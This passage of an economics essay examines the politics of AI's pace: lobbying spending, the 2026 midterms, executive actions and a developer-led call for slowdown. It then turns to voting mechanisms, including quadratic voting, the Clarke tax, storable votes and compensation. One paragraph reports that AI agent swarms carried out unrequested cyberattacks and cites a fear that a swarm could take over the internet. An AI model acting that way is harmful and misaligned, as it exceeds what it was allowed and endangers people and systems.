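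AI super PACs spent only $79 million on House and Senate races during the whole campaign, equal to about 0.5% of the more than $16 billion that candidates and groups of all kinds raised. (The widely quoted $250 million includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.) In the earlier calculation, a change of pace that raised the value of AI companies by 1% was worth $50 billion to shareholders, more than 600 times what the super PACs spent. If money could easily buy a faster pace, we would expect investors to spend far more. Perhaps it can't, or perhaps each investor also relies on the others to pay. Investors may also have cheaper ways to influence policy, such as calling the White House.

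### What the industry has won and lost

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's main demand is a single national framework in place of differing state laws. Companies argue that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China.

Congress has not blocked state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on them from a budget bill. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 proposed a compromise that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), even though one of them, Lori Trahan, had helped write it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)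 reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The cautious side has not won a national law either. In late September, the only AI measure that Congress seemed at all likely to pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Deadlock favours speed because developers face no national limits, but it also leaves states free to regulate.

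The industry has had more success with the White House. An executive order in June 2026 let companies decide whether to have the government review new models, as Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The administration has also opposed state laws, pressing Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia campaigned against AI money and won a seat in the state Senate, according to Axios.

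This support has limits. Also in June, the government banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law, since Congress has passed no AI safety law that would have allowed the ban.

### Developers who asked to go slower

On 12 September 2026, several of the most powerful people in the industry asked for slower AI development. This conflicts with the simple version of Olson's argument, in which developers push for speed and a scattered public bears the risks.

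Amodei published an essay that morning calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. It gave two reasons:

- AI had begun to help build its successors, which was making progress much faster.
- A swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all expressed support by the evening.

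Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI promised to follow. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver for the second step, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

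The White House refused to slow down. President Trump told reporters the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. A day later he called the warnings "a hoax". According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

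The administration later agreed to some of what Amodei had asked for. Its September accord with the companies recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's second essay. But the accord did not limit the pace of development.

Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. Economists' standard answer is that such regulation often doesn't ruin them. George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want rules because rules keep out new competitors. Sacks made the same accusation in September, calling the proposal a bid for "regulatory capture". Karpf (2026) supports regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit would tend to protect whoever was in front. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach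 would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

This doesn't show that the developers were insincere, because the prisoner's dilemma described earlier gives even a company that wants a slowdown a reason not to slow down alone. Four or five companies are also the kind of small group that Olson thought could cooperate, if the law let them. Some of what they did was costly, such as Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's sale of shares until at least 2027, citing safety work. But experts who spoke to the Associated Press thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set their own safety terms (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

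The AI industry does not lobby for a single policy, so a government that simply served the best-organised companies would have had trouble working out what they wanted. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. So did Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers compete to buy. OpenAI said it wanted mandatory national safety rules, but its president was among the biggest donors to a network that wanted light regulation.

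Contributions don't explain the White House's position well, since it turned down most of the leading developers. Competition with China and the hope of economic growth seem to have mattered more. Public opinion was not a reason to refuse either. The Associated Press reported that 67% of adults in the September AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

### Cautious donors

Public First and its allies show that people who fear AI can organise too. Besides Anthropic and Amodei, their donors include Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose super PAC, You Can Push Back, focuses mainly on AI regulation. White reports that it spent $977,000 to help Manny Rutinel win his primary in Colorado. Rutinel went on to beat Evans.

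Fear alone doesn't explain these donations. In an earlier example, avoiding a faster pace was worth $10,000 to a frightened person. Even for that person, a $25 donation would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of the faster pace by at least 0.25 percentage points. A donor who also cares about other people has much more reason to give. If the donor values the benefit to each of 330 million Americans at $1, a $1 million donation is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a good outcome by at least about 0.3 percentage points.

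Cautious donors make it less likely that organised developers will lobby unopposed, as they did in the Grossman–Helpman calculation. But these donors don't necessarily represent the 64% who think AI is moving too fast. A rich person's fear counts for more than a poor person's in lobbying, and most of the 64% give nothing. The donors' motives are also not always separate from business. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws against Sunday alcohol sales had support from Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and from bootleggers, who profited when the shops were closed. A coalition for slower AI could likewise include people who fear a catastrophe and companies that want to keep their lead.

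### When the costs fall on the neighbours

Data centres reverse the usual advantage. Noise and pressure on the water supply affect the people who live nearby, so each of them has a fairly large stake. They can also meet at a council hearing, where they will notice who doesn't turn up. In Wilson's terms, a data centre turns client politics into interest-group politics, with an organised company against organised residents. The residents often won in 2026, as the local ballot measures showed.

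Their success can be inefficient for the reason Olson gave, except that here the costs are concentrated and the gains are spread out. In the earlier example of a town, a data centre brought other Americans 60 times what it cost the residents, but each gained only $1, too little for them to organise. If only the residents lobbied a national government, it would still approve the data centre as long as a was above 0.017. But a town council answers only to the town, so it would refuse however much it cared about its residents' welfare.

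These local groups give people who want slower AI an organisation that they would have struggled to build themselves. Trade unions can do the same, since they already have members, staff and money. Olson's by-product theory suggests that a large cautious majority is most likely to gain influence in this way. But such groups have their own priorities. A residents' group worried about electricity bills may drop its opposition if the developer pays the community enough, and the people who fear a catastrophe would then lose an ally without getting a slower pace.

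## Quadratic voting and other rules that count intensity

Lobbying lets people with strong preferences influence a decision, but it works best for those who are rich or already organised. Some economists would rather have voters express strength of preference on the ballot itself. In quadratic voting, the best-known proposal, people buy votes, and v votes cost v² dollars, so two votes cost $4 and ten cost $100. The side with more votes wins, and the money goes back to the voters in roughly equal shares.

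Whether strong preferences deserve extra weight is a separate, ethical question. Even someone who thinks they do needs a rule that measures the strength of preferences accurately and that voters can't easily exploit.

### Why the price has to be quadratic

Suppose a voter values an outcome at u dollars and believes that each vote they buy raises its chance by k. Each vote is then worth ku dollars to them. Since v votes cost v² dollars, their expected net gain is kuv − v². The marginal cost of a vote is 2v, so they buy votes until 2v = ku, which gives v = ku/2. The number of votes they buy is therefore proportional to u.

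Suppose everyone in the 100-person example believes that k is 0.002. Each of the 64 opponents of a faster pace buys 1 vote for $1. Each of the 8 supporters buys 12 votes for $144, and the 28 indifferent people buy none. The faster pace wins 96 votes to 64, the same ratio as the $96,000 of gains to the $64,000 of losses.

The result doesn't depend on the value of k, as long as everyone agrees on it. If k were half as large, everybody would buy half as many votes and the faster pace would win by 48 to 32. But if supporters thought their votes were less than two-thirds as likely to matter as opponents thought theirs were, the slower pace would win.

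The voters pay $1,216 in total. If each payment goes in equal shares to the other 99 people, an opponent gets back about $12, which does little to make up for losing $1,000.

*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) proves that no pricing rule except the quadratic one makes the votes match the total valuations in every case. If v votes cost v to the power a, people buy votes in proportion to u to the power 1/(a − 1), so their votes are proportional to u only when a is 2. The table shows the results of other pricing rules in the 100-person example and in the version where each supporter gains only $3,000, which makes the slower pace efficient. The totals are scaled so that each opponent casts one vote.

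| Cost of v votes | Faster v slower, supporters gain $12,000 | Faster v slower, supporters gain $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | 1,152 to 64 | 72 to 64 |
| v² | 96 to 64 | 24 to 64 |
| v³ | 28 to 64 | 14 to 64 |
| One free vote each | 8 to 64 | 8 to 64 |

Only the quadratic price leads to the efficient pace in both columns. As a falls towards 1, the person with the strongest preference decides the outcome alone. As a rises, everyone buys about one vote, and the rule turns into ordinary majority voting.

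### What happens when voters think strategically

The calculation above takes k as given, but in a real vote k depends on what everyone else does. Lalley and Weyl (2014) analyse this problem in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*. They assume that valuations are independent draws from one distribution with upper and lower limits, that every voter knows this distribution, and that voters care only about their expected gain minus what they pay. They also smooth the result near a tie, so that a tiny margin doesn't swing the whole outcome. Under these assumptions, the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Their 2018 paper gives the usual rate as 1/N for N voters, so doubling the population halves the loss.

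In this model k is nearly the same for most voters, but a few extreme voters can behave very differently. Suppose the average valuation favours a faster pace. If the faster side were going to win by only a few votes, any opponent who stood to lose a lot would buy enough votes to reverse the result. The winning margin therefore has to be large enough to deter almost all such opponents. It can settle at roughly the most votes that an opponent with the largest possible loss would be willing to buy. Occasionally the electorate includes someone at that extreme who overturns the result, but the probability of this falls in proportion to 1/N.

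The 100-person example has a margin of about this size. An opponent acting alone would need just over 33 votes to reverse the result, which would cost about $1,089, more than the $1,000 the opponent stands to lose. The citizen from earlier who would lose $40,000 would buy 40 votes for $1,600, and the slower pace would win by 103 to 96. This outcome is also efficient, because this person's loss brings the total down to −$7,000.

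The predicted margin is small for a whole country. If the largest possible loss is $10 million, the margin is about 3,160 votes, because 3,160 squared is roughly 10 million. That is about one hundred-thousandth of a vote for each of the 270 million US adults. A few thousand people who each spent $1 to express an opinion could therefore decide the pace of AI for everyone.

This makes it hard to believe that voters would behave as the model predicts. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) think social and psychological forces would mostly determine how people vote under this system. In the 100-person example, if a sense of duty led everyone with a stake to buy one extra vote, the result would reverse, with 128 votes against the faster pace and 104 for it.

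The assumption of independent valuations is also doubtful for AI, as noted earlier. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, uses approximations to study departures from the basic model. According to Lalley and Weyl, this work covers collusion, uncertainty about the distribution and imperfectly rational voters, and rarely finds more than a very small loss of welfare.

### More than two options

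A decision about pace could have more than two options, such as a full stop, a slow pace and full speed. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extends the quadratic price to any number of options. Each voter can buy votes for or against every option, and pays for each option in proportion to the square of the number of votes bought on it. The payments go to the other voters.

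The option with the most net votes is the most likely to win, but it isn't certain to. If option j has a net total of V_j votes, its chance of winning is e^(V_j) divided by the sum of e^(V) over all the options. With net totals of 1 for a full stop, 3 for a slow pace and 2 for full speed, the chances are 9%, 67% and 24%. If the slow pace were five votes ahead of both rivals, it would win about 99% of the time.

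Eguia and colleagues prove that in a large enough group the efficient option wins almost certainly and each person pays almost nothing. Voters must be able to vote against options as well as for them, or the group can choose an inefficient one. The rule adds up scores, so it can't produce a circular result like the earlier one among the cautious, moderate and all-or-nothing voters.

The proof again assumes that valuations are drawn independently from a distribution all the voters know, and that preferences are quasi-linear, so a person's wealth can't affect what the outcome is worth to them. The rule may be inefficient in small groups, and voters can manipulate the result by working together. Eguia and colleagues think the rule suits large groups of firms or shareholders better than citizens, who are more averse to risk and have unequal wealth. They don't propose it as the main way for a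 democracy to settle ideological questions.

### The Clarke tax

The Clarke tax, or pivot mechanism, is an older approach that asks people to state their valuations outright and gives them a reason to be honest. It comes from work by William Vickrey in 1961 and Edward Clarke in 1971. The group adopts a faster pace if the stated valuations of it add up to more than zero. Only someone whose statement changes the decision pays a tax, which equals the net amount that the change costs everyone else.

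In the 100-person example, the total is +$32,000, so the faster pace goes ahead. Removing any one supporter would lower the total to +$20,000, and removing any one opponent would raise it to +$33,000. No single person changes the decision, so nobody pays anything.

If the citizen who would lose $40,000 replaces one opponent, their statement reverses the decision, because the other 99 valuations add up to +$33,000. They pay $33,000 in tax but are still $7,000 better off than with the faster pace. Exaggerating can't reduce the tax, because the amount depends only on what the others say. But someone who would lose $20,000 and claimed $40,000 would pay $33,000 to avoid that smaller loss.

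Two people acting together can defeat the rule at no cost. If two ordinary opponents each claim a loss of $100,000, the total falls to −$166,000. Removing either claim still leaves it at −$66,000, so neither person alone changes the decision, and neither pays. Lalley and Weyl object to this weakness and to the rule's large, unpredictable payments. A citizen who fears a $40,000 loss may not have $33,000 available.

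Returning the tax to the voters is also hard. If the $33,000 were divided among the eight supporters in proportion to the gains they said they lost, each would have a reason to exaggerate.

### When the tax counts as a loss

Economists who favour the Clarke tax have often treated the money it collects as unimportant. Drexl and Kleiner, in *Why Voting?*, treat money that leaves the group as a loss to its members. They look for the best rule that meets four conditions:

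- Honesty is every voter's best policy, whatever the others do.
- The decision doesn't depend on who holds which valuation.
- The group needs no money from outside.
- Nobody does better by staying away.

They prove that a rule of this kind can't return any of the payments. A group must therefore choose between making better decisions and keeping its money.

In their example, each of two people has a valuation that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3. Always making the efficient decision would be worth 1 on average. The Clarke tax achieves this but takes half the benefit in payments, leaving 0.5. Requiring both people to agree sometimes leads to a worse decision, but it requires no payments and is worth 0.75.

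For many distributions, the best rule is a vote without payments, with a threshold that depends on the average strength of feeling on each side. This threshold is Schmitz and Tröger's b/(1 + b). The result requires extreme valuations to become rare quickly. More exactly, among people whose gain is at least x, the share who gain only slightly more than x must not fall as x rises, and the same must hold for losses. Bell curves and uniform distributions meet this condition.

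Valuations of AI's pace may well not meet that condition. A long tail can make the share fall as x rises, and if it falls everywhere, Drexl and Kleiner find that the Clarke tax is best. They also find that the Clarke tax does better than any voting threshold in a large population when the planner knows how many people are on each side but not whether the average valuation is positive or negative, because no threshold can be right in both cases. Polls on AI give us much the same information, since they show the size of each side but not whether the largest stakes make the average positive or negative. The case for plain voting is therefore weaker here than in Drexl and Kleiner's main result, although the Clarke tax would still be open to collusion.

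Quadratic voting falls outside their proof because the best number of votes to buy depends on what a voter expects others to do, which is why it can return the money it collects. But they also find that, whatever the valuations, at least half the voters do at least as well under a simple majority vote as under any rule that meets the four conditions. The 64 opponents in the 100-person example would likewise do better under a simple majority vote than under quadratic voting, so they would have good reason to vote against adopting it for this decision.

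### Votes for sale in an unequal society

The most obvious objection to quadratic voting is that rich people can afford more votes. Lalley and Weyl acknowledge that charging real money may be unjust when wealth is unequal, citing a 2017 paper by Ben Laurence and Itai Sher. Laurence and Sher point out that people buy votes in proportion to their willingness to pay (WTP), which depends on wealth as well as how much the outcome affects their wellbeing.

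If rich and poor people have the same mix of views, the extra votes that rich people buy split between the two sides in the same proportions as everyone else's, and quadratic voting still picks the option with the greatest total wellbeing. If rich people tend to want one option and poor people the other, a simple majority vote can do better.

In the earlier version of the example where the eight supporters are richer, their $12,000 gains are each equivalent to only $3,000 for an opponent, so the faster pace lowers total wellbeing. Quadratic voting still adopts it, by 96 votes to 64, while a majority vote rejects it. The faster pace raises total wellbeing only if each supporter's gain is equivalent to more than $8,000 for an opponent, but quadratic voting adopts it whenever that figure is above $2,000. Majority voting therefore makes the better choice between $2,000 and $8,000, and quadratic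 voting does above $8,000.

The government could correct for this by charging rich people more. If votes cost the eight supporters four times as much, each would buy 3 votes for $36, and the faster pace would lose 64 votes to 24. But officials would have to decide how much less a dollar matters to a rich person, which is partly a moral judgment. Many voters might also resent a price that depended on their wealth.

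Laurence and Sher's second objection doesn't depend on the outcome. They argue that citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence major public decisions, and that a price on votes gives poor people less opportunity.

One reply is that money already influences politics in other ways. *Voting Squared* (2015), by Eric Posner and Weyl, makes the case for quadratic voting in elections and legislation, and they have argued that it could replace some of that influence. The rising price of votes limits what a fortune can buy. The $25 million that Marc Andreessen gave to Leading the Future would buy 5,000 votes, as many as 5,000 people would get by spending $1 each. But donors could buy votes and still fund campaigns, so the total influence of money might not fall.

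### How cheap it is to cheat

Because each extra vote costs more than the last, a group can save money by spreading its purchases across its members. If the 64 opponents all agreed to buy 1.6 votes instead of 1, they would win by 102 to 96, and each would pay an extra $1.56.

The 28 indifferent people are an even cheaper source of votes. If each bought 1.2 votes against the faster pace, the slower pace would win by about 98 to 96. These votes would cost about $40 altogether, while one person would pay about $1,130 for the same number. An opponent with $1,000 at stake could easily cover the $40 and offer each of the 28 a small reward.

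A secret ballot would make such deals harder to enforce, because someone who took the reward could vote the other way or not at all. The supporters could also buy more votes if they found out about the deal. These defences would work better against a conspiracy of strangers than against an organisation whose members already agree. A trade union or an industry association could simply recommend how many votes to buy.

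### Voters who put no price on the risk

Lalley and Weyl's theorem assumes that every valuation has a limit. If the total is measured by willingness to accept (WTA), people who wouldn't accept a faster pace for any amount of money can veto it. They have no veto under quadratic voting, because they have to buy their votes with the money they have.

The opponent from earlier who believes a faster pace would add a 15% risk of death would pay about $19,000 a year to be certain of preventing it. Even with that amount counted, total willingness to pay still favors the faster pace.

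But someone who buys votes pays a fairly small sum for a slightly better chance of getting their preferred pace, rather than a large sum to guarantee it. They can therefore value the outcome at what a dollar is worth to them now, before any large sacrifice. By that measure, avoiding the risk is worth $36,000 a year, or 15% of the $240,000 value of a year of life. If everyone pays for their votes yearly, this person buys about 36 votes for $1,300, and the slower pace wins by 99 to 96. When a few voters fear very large losses, quadratic voting can thus reject a pace that passes the total WTP test.

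A voter willing to spend everything they have, with savings of $250,000, could buy 500 votes, more than three times as many as the rest of the 100 people combined. In the national calculation above, ten such voters would have 5,000 votes, more than the predicted margin of 3,160. Patients who expect to die without faster AI might be just as willing to spend all they have. The national pace could then depend on which group had more members and larger savings.

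A spending limit would prevent this. With a limit of $100, for example, nobody could buy more than 10 votes. But the rule would then treat someone willing to pay $12,000 much the same as someone willing to pay everything they own, and the largest stakes could determine which pace is efficient.

### Voice credits

Quadratic voting can also work without money, which removes the advantage of wealth. Every voter gets the same number of voice credits to spend across many decisions, and casting v votes on any one of them uses v² credits.

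On a single question, however, quadratic voting with equal credits gives the same result as majority rule. The credits have no other use, so everyone with a preference spends them all. With 100 credits each, every opponent and supporter casts 10 votes, and the faster pace loses 640 to 80.

Credits measure intensity only when voters have to give up influence over something else. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) presents a simple model in which voters expect an extra vote to matter equally on every issue. The number of votes a person casts on an issue is then proportional to the issue's value to them, divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of the values they place on all the issues.

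Suppose the ballot has one other issue, worth $5,000 to each voter. Each opponent casts about 2 votes on AI and each supporter about 9, so the faster pace loses by 126 to 74. If the other issue is worth $20,000 to each voter, the opponents save more of their credits for it, and the faster pace wins by 41 to 32. The result changes when the other issue is worth about $10,650. The pace of AI would therefore depend on what else was on the ballot, even though nobody's valuation of that pace had changed.

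Equal credits also give everyone the same total influence. Someone whose life depends on several of the decisions gets no more credits than someone hardly affected by any.

### Storable votes

Storable votes, a system developed by the economist Alessandra Casella, let people concentrate their votes without quadratic voting's rising price for each extra vote. In a version for large elections, everyone gets one vote on each proposal and a bonus vote to add to the one they choose, so a person who cares most about AI can cast two votes on that proposal.

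Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, found that people in laboratory experiments cast more votes on the decisions that mattered more to them. They didn't follow the theoretically best strategy exactly, but the results were almost as efficient as the theory predicted.

Storable votes are better suited to closer contests, though, because a single bonus vote can't help a very small minority win. If all 8 supporters in the 100-person example used their bonus votes on AI and no opponent did, the supporters would still lose by 64 to 16. To win, they would need a bonus worth more than seven ordinary votes.

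### Trials on public policy

Casella and Sanchez tested both systems on four proposals that campaigners were preparing for California's November 2016 ballot. The proposals concerned bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bond issues. In May 2016 the researchers recruited 647 Californians online and asked how they would vote on each proposal. Participants then divided 100 points among the four to show how much each mattered to them.

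After data cleaning, the sample included 306 people who used storable votes and 313 who used a simplified form of quadratic voting. The second group could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with 1.2 each, two with 1.5 each or one with 2. To give people a reason to choose carefully, the researchers promised that if a proposal passed, they would give $250 to an organisation that supported it.

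Neither system changed any result. The immigration proposal came closest, failing by 136 to 130 under majority voting and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting.

Casella and Sanchez then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group. They scored each system on a scale where 0% matches random decisions and 100% means the side with more points always wins. Quadratic voting averaged 98%, compared with 94% for majority voting in the same group. Storable votes averaged 85%, compared with 71% for majority voting in that group. None of these differences was statistically significant, and majority voting left little room for improvement in the quadratic group.

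A minority won at least one proposal in 30% of the quadratic simulations and 35% of the storable ones. Among these simulations, total welfare fell in 31% of the quadratic ones and 11% of the storable ones. One reason may be that people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, although it was optimal in theory for only 24%.

The researchers avoided proposals that were likely to produce a landslide. The heaviest vote also counted only twice as much as an ordinary one, so the 8 supporters of a faster pace would still have lost to the 64 opponents. The trial gives some support to counting intensity when opinion is nearly even, but it didn't test the system on a majority as lopsided as the one on AI.

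In a study published in 2017, David Quarfoot and colleagues randomly assigned survey respondents either to use quadratic voting, buying votes on policy issues from a fixed budget, or to rate the issues on an ordinary scale. They found some initial evidence that quadratic voting gave a clearer picture of the people with the strongest preferences. Such a survey could help with the problem noted earlier, that ordinary rating scales can't detect a long tail. But the survey was designed by Collective Decision Engines, a company that Posner and Weyl founded to sell quadratic voting.

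Eguia and colleagues report that the Democratic majority in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to set budget priorities in 2019. Members spent voice credits on proposals that requested $120 million in total, when $40 million of public money was available. Credits work best for this kind of decision, because a member who spends them on one proposal has fewer left for the others. This was a practical exercise with no comparison group, so it does not show whether an ordinary vote would have produced different priorities.

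### Trials on AI

Two experiments applied quadratic voting to the behaviour of AI models. Both used Inclusive.AI, an online platform where people discuss a question with a chatbot and with each other before they vote. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either quadratic voting or a method in which each extra vote did not take more tokens than the last. They also randomly assigned them to have either equal numbers of tokens or an unequal split in which 20% of people held 80% of the tokens.

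In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues recruited 183 people, including people with visual impairments and people from the Global South, to vote on how an image generator should handle a request that invites stereotypes, such as a picture of a nurse helping a CEO. In the first round, the share of tokens given to an option that would have used more information about the user was about 11 percentage points lower among people using quadratic voting than among other participants. Participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens for everyone as the most democratic method.

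In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues asked 114 Americans how an AI model should describe a video of a 2020 presidential debate. In all four groups, providing more specific facts received the largest average share of tokens, between 33% and 43%. Quadratic voting and equal tokens each raised people's confidence in the process by roughly half a point on a five-point scale.

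These ratings show that ordinary users can accept quadratic voting and find it fair, but they don't show whether it chose the options people valued most, because neither experiment separately measured how much each option was worth to the participants. The groups whose votes the researchers compared had only 24 to 30 people each, so differences between them could easily be due to chance.

None of these trials asked how fast AI should develop. A trial that gave everyone equal credits and asked only about pace would reproduce the opinion polls. A more useful trial would put pace on the same ballot as issues such as housing, health care and immigration. Since AI came last among 13 issues in one poll, many people who want a slower pace might spend few credits on it. If each of the 64 opponents spent 1 of their 100 credits on AI, each of the 8 supporters would have to spend more than 64 to win.

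## Paying the cautious majority to accept a faster pace

Quadratic voting would let the 8 supporters in the 100-person example win, but it would give the 64 opponents almost nothing for their losses. The supporters could instead pay the opponents to agree, which economists call a side payment.

### When the winners could pay but don't

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the test mentioned earlier. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which harmed landowners but helped people who bought bread. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor considered it "a political question" whether to compensate the landowners.

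The faster pace in the 100-person example passes this test. Full compensation would cost $64,000, or $8,000 for each supporter, and would leave the supporters $32,000 better off in total. But the opponents have no reason to change their votes just because the supporters could pay them. If the supporters do pay, any total between $64,000 and $96,000 can leave both sides better off. At $80,000, each opponent would gain $250 and each supporter $2,000, after compensation.

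In *How to value a person's life*, the philosopher John Broome (2022) complains that neither Kaldor nor Hicks gave a real argument for the test, and recalls that Tibor Scitovsky had found a contradiction in it by 1941. Suppose one policy gives Adam two loaves and Eve one egg, while another gives Adam one loaf and Eve two eggs. Both would rather have a loaf and an egg than two loaves or two eggs.

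- If they switch from the first policy to the second, Eve gains an egg. She could give it to Adam, who would then be better off than with two loaves.
- If they switch back, Adam gains a loaf. He could give it to Eve, who would then be better off than with two eggs.

Switching from either policy to the other passes the test, so each counts as better than the other. The problem doesn't arise if relative prices stay the same, but a large change in AI's pace could alter prices and wages throughout the economy. Actually paying the compensation avoids the contradiction, because everyone can compare what they end up with to what they had before.

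### Buying only as many votes as necessary

Supporters who need only a majority don't have to compensate everyone. If the 28 indifferent people vote for the faster pace, perhaps in return for a dollar each, it has 36 votes. The other 15 votes needed for a majority would cost just over $15,000. The remaining 49 opponents would get nothing and lose $49,000 between them.

The table shows how the cost depends on the voting rule. The last column gives the smallest gain per supporter that would make the purchase worthwhile.

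| Rule | Opponents to pay | Cost | Gain needed per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, indifferent people vote yes | 15 | $15,000 | $1,875 |
| Majority, indifferent people abstain | 29 | $29,000 | $3,625 |
| Two-thirds, indifferent people vote yes | 31 | $31,000 | $3,875 |
| Unanimity | 64 | $64,000 | $8,000 |

The faster pace is efficient only if each supporter gains more than $8,000. Under any voting rule short of unanimity, the supporters can buy a change whose losses exceed its gains. If they gained $3,000 each, for a total of $24,000, they could pay $15,000 for a majority and keep $9,000, but the group as a whole would lose $40,000.

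To block the change, the 49 unpaid opponents would need to win back only one of the 15. If they could pool their money and always bid last, the supporters' cheapest safe plan would be to pay all 64 opponents in full, and an inefficient change would not be worth buying. But 49 people with $1,000 each at stake face the free-rider problem described earlier and may never organise a counter-offer.

Most democracies ban buying votes. A legislature can do something similar by directing money to particular regions or occupations, and it has little reason to pay more of them than it needs for a majority.

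### Why millions of people can't simply bargain

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the British economist Ronald Coase described how bargaining could make a vote unnecessary. He imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land, where a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to do without it, so keeping it means giving up that payment. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him, so the law affects who pays whom but not the number of cattle.

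The same reasoning applies to the 100-person example. If the public has a right to the present pace, the supporters can buy its consent for $64,000. If developers have a right to go faster, the opponents would offer at most $64,000 to stop them, but the supporters would want at least $96,000 to slow down. The faster pace goes ahead either way, as long as the opponents would pay as much to prevent it as they would accept to allow it.

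Coase assumed that bargaining cost nothing, an assumption he called "very unrealistic". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He thought government regulation might work better when smoke from a factory affects a vast number of people. He also warned that regulators make mistakes and face political pressure, so it may sometimes be best to do nothing.

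Administrative costs alone might not prevent a deal on AI. If every group in the example were a million times larger, the net benefit would still be $320 per person, and a government can send out payments for much less than that. The bigger obstacle is that people have reasons to bargain dishonestly. If the deal needs everyone's consent and 63 opponents have accepted $1,000, the last one can demand almost $33,000. If two people try this, the supporters can't afford both demands. Smaller exaggerations can also ruin the deal. If each opponent claimed a loss of $1,600, the total would be $102,400, more than the supporters gain. Each supporter, meanwhile, has a reason to understate their gain and leave the others to pay.

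A government can stop anyone from holding out by fixing a payment and holding a vote on the whole package, but it still has to decide whom to pay. If it can't distinguish the opponents from the indifferent people, it has to pay all 92 of them, which costs $92,000 and leaves each supporter only $500. Taxes that discourage work make this harder. If each dollar of revenue costs taxpayers $1.25, the supporters can afford the $80,000 it costs to pay only the opponents, but not the $115,000 it costs to pay all 92 people.

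*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which compensation works. The government taxes workers whose wages rise because of AI and gives the money to workers whose wages fall. It can tell the two groups apart, and the tax doesn't make anyone work less. Even so, to keep the ratio between the two groups' after-tax wages constant, the government must take a growing share of the winners' wages as AI improves.

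A tax on wages could also miss most of the gains. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that if AI can do every economically valuable task better than people, the gains will go mainly to a small group, such as the owners of AI companies and data centres, unless there is redistribution. To redistribute these gains, the government would have to tax profits or wealth instead.

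### When people don't know whether they will win

Compensation is also difficult to arrange if nobody knows who will need it. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) show that voters can reject a reform that would benefit most of them. Suppose 40 out of 100 voters know that they will gain $5 each. The other 60 know only that 20 of them will gain $5 and 40 will lose $3. If everyone knew their own outcome, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But the 60 uncertain voters would together gain $100 and lose $120, an average loss of about 33 cents each, so they vote no and the whole group gives up a net gain of $180.

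The result doesn't require voters to be irrational or afraid of risk. Fernandez and Rodrik think it helps explain the history of trade reform in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments there opened their economies to trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the policy's strongest defenders.

Uncertainty can also lead people to vote for a reform that most of them end up disliking, but they can repeal it once they see its effects. If they reject a reform, they learn nothing new and will probably reject it again. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo. Antonio Ciccone replied in a comment with the same title, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), that a reform encourages people to move into the activities that benefit from it. Those who have moved will then vote to keep it, even if they would have opposed it had they known from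 the start how it would affect them.

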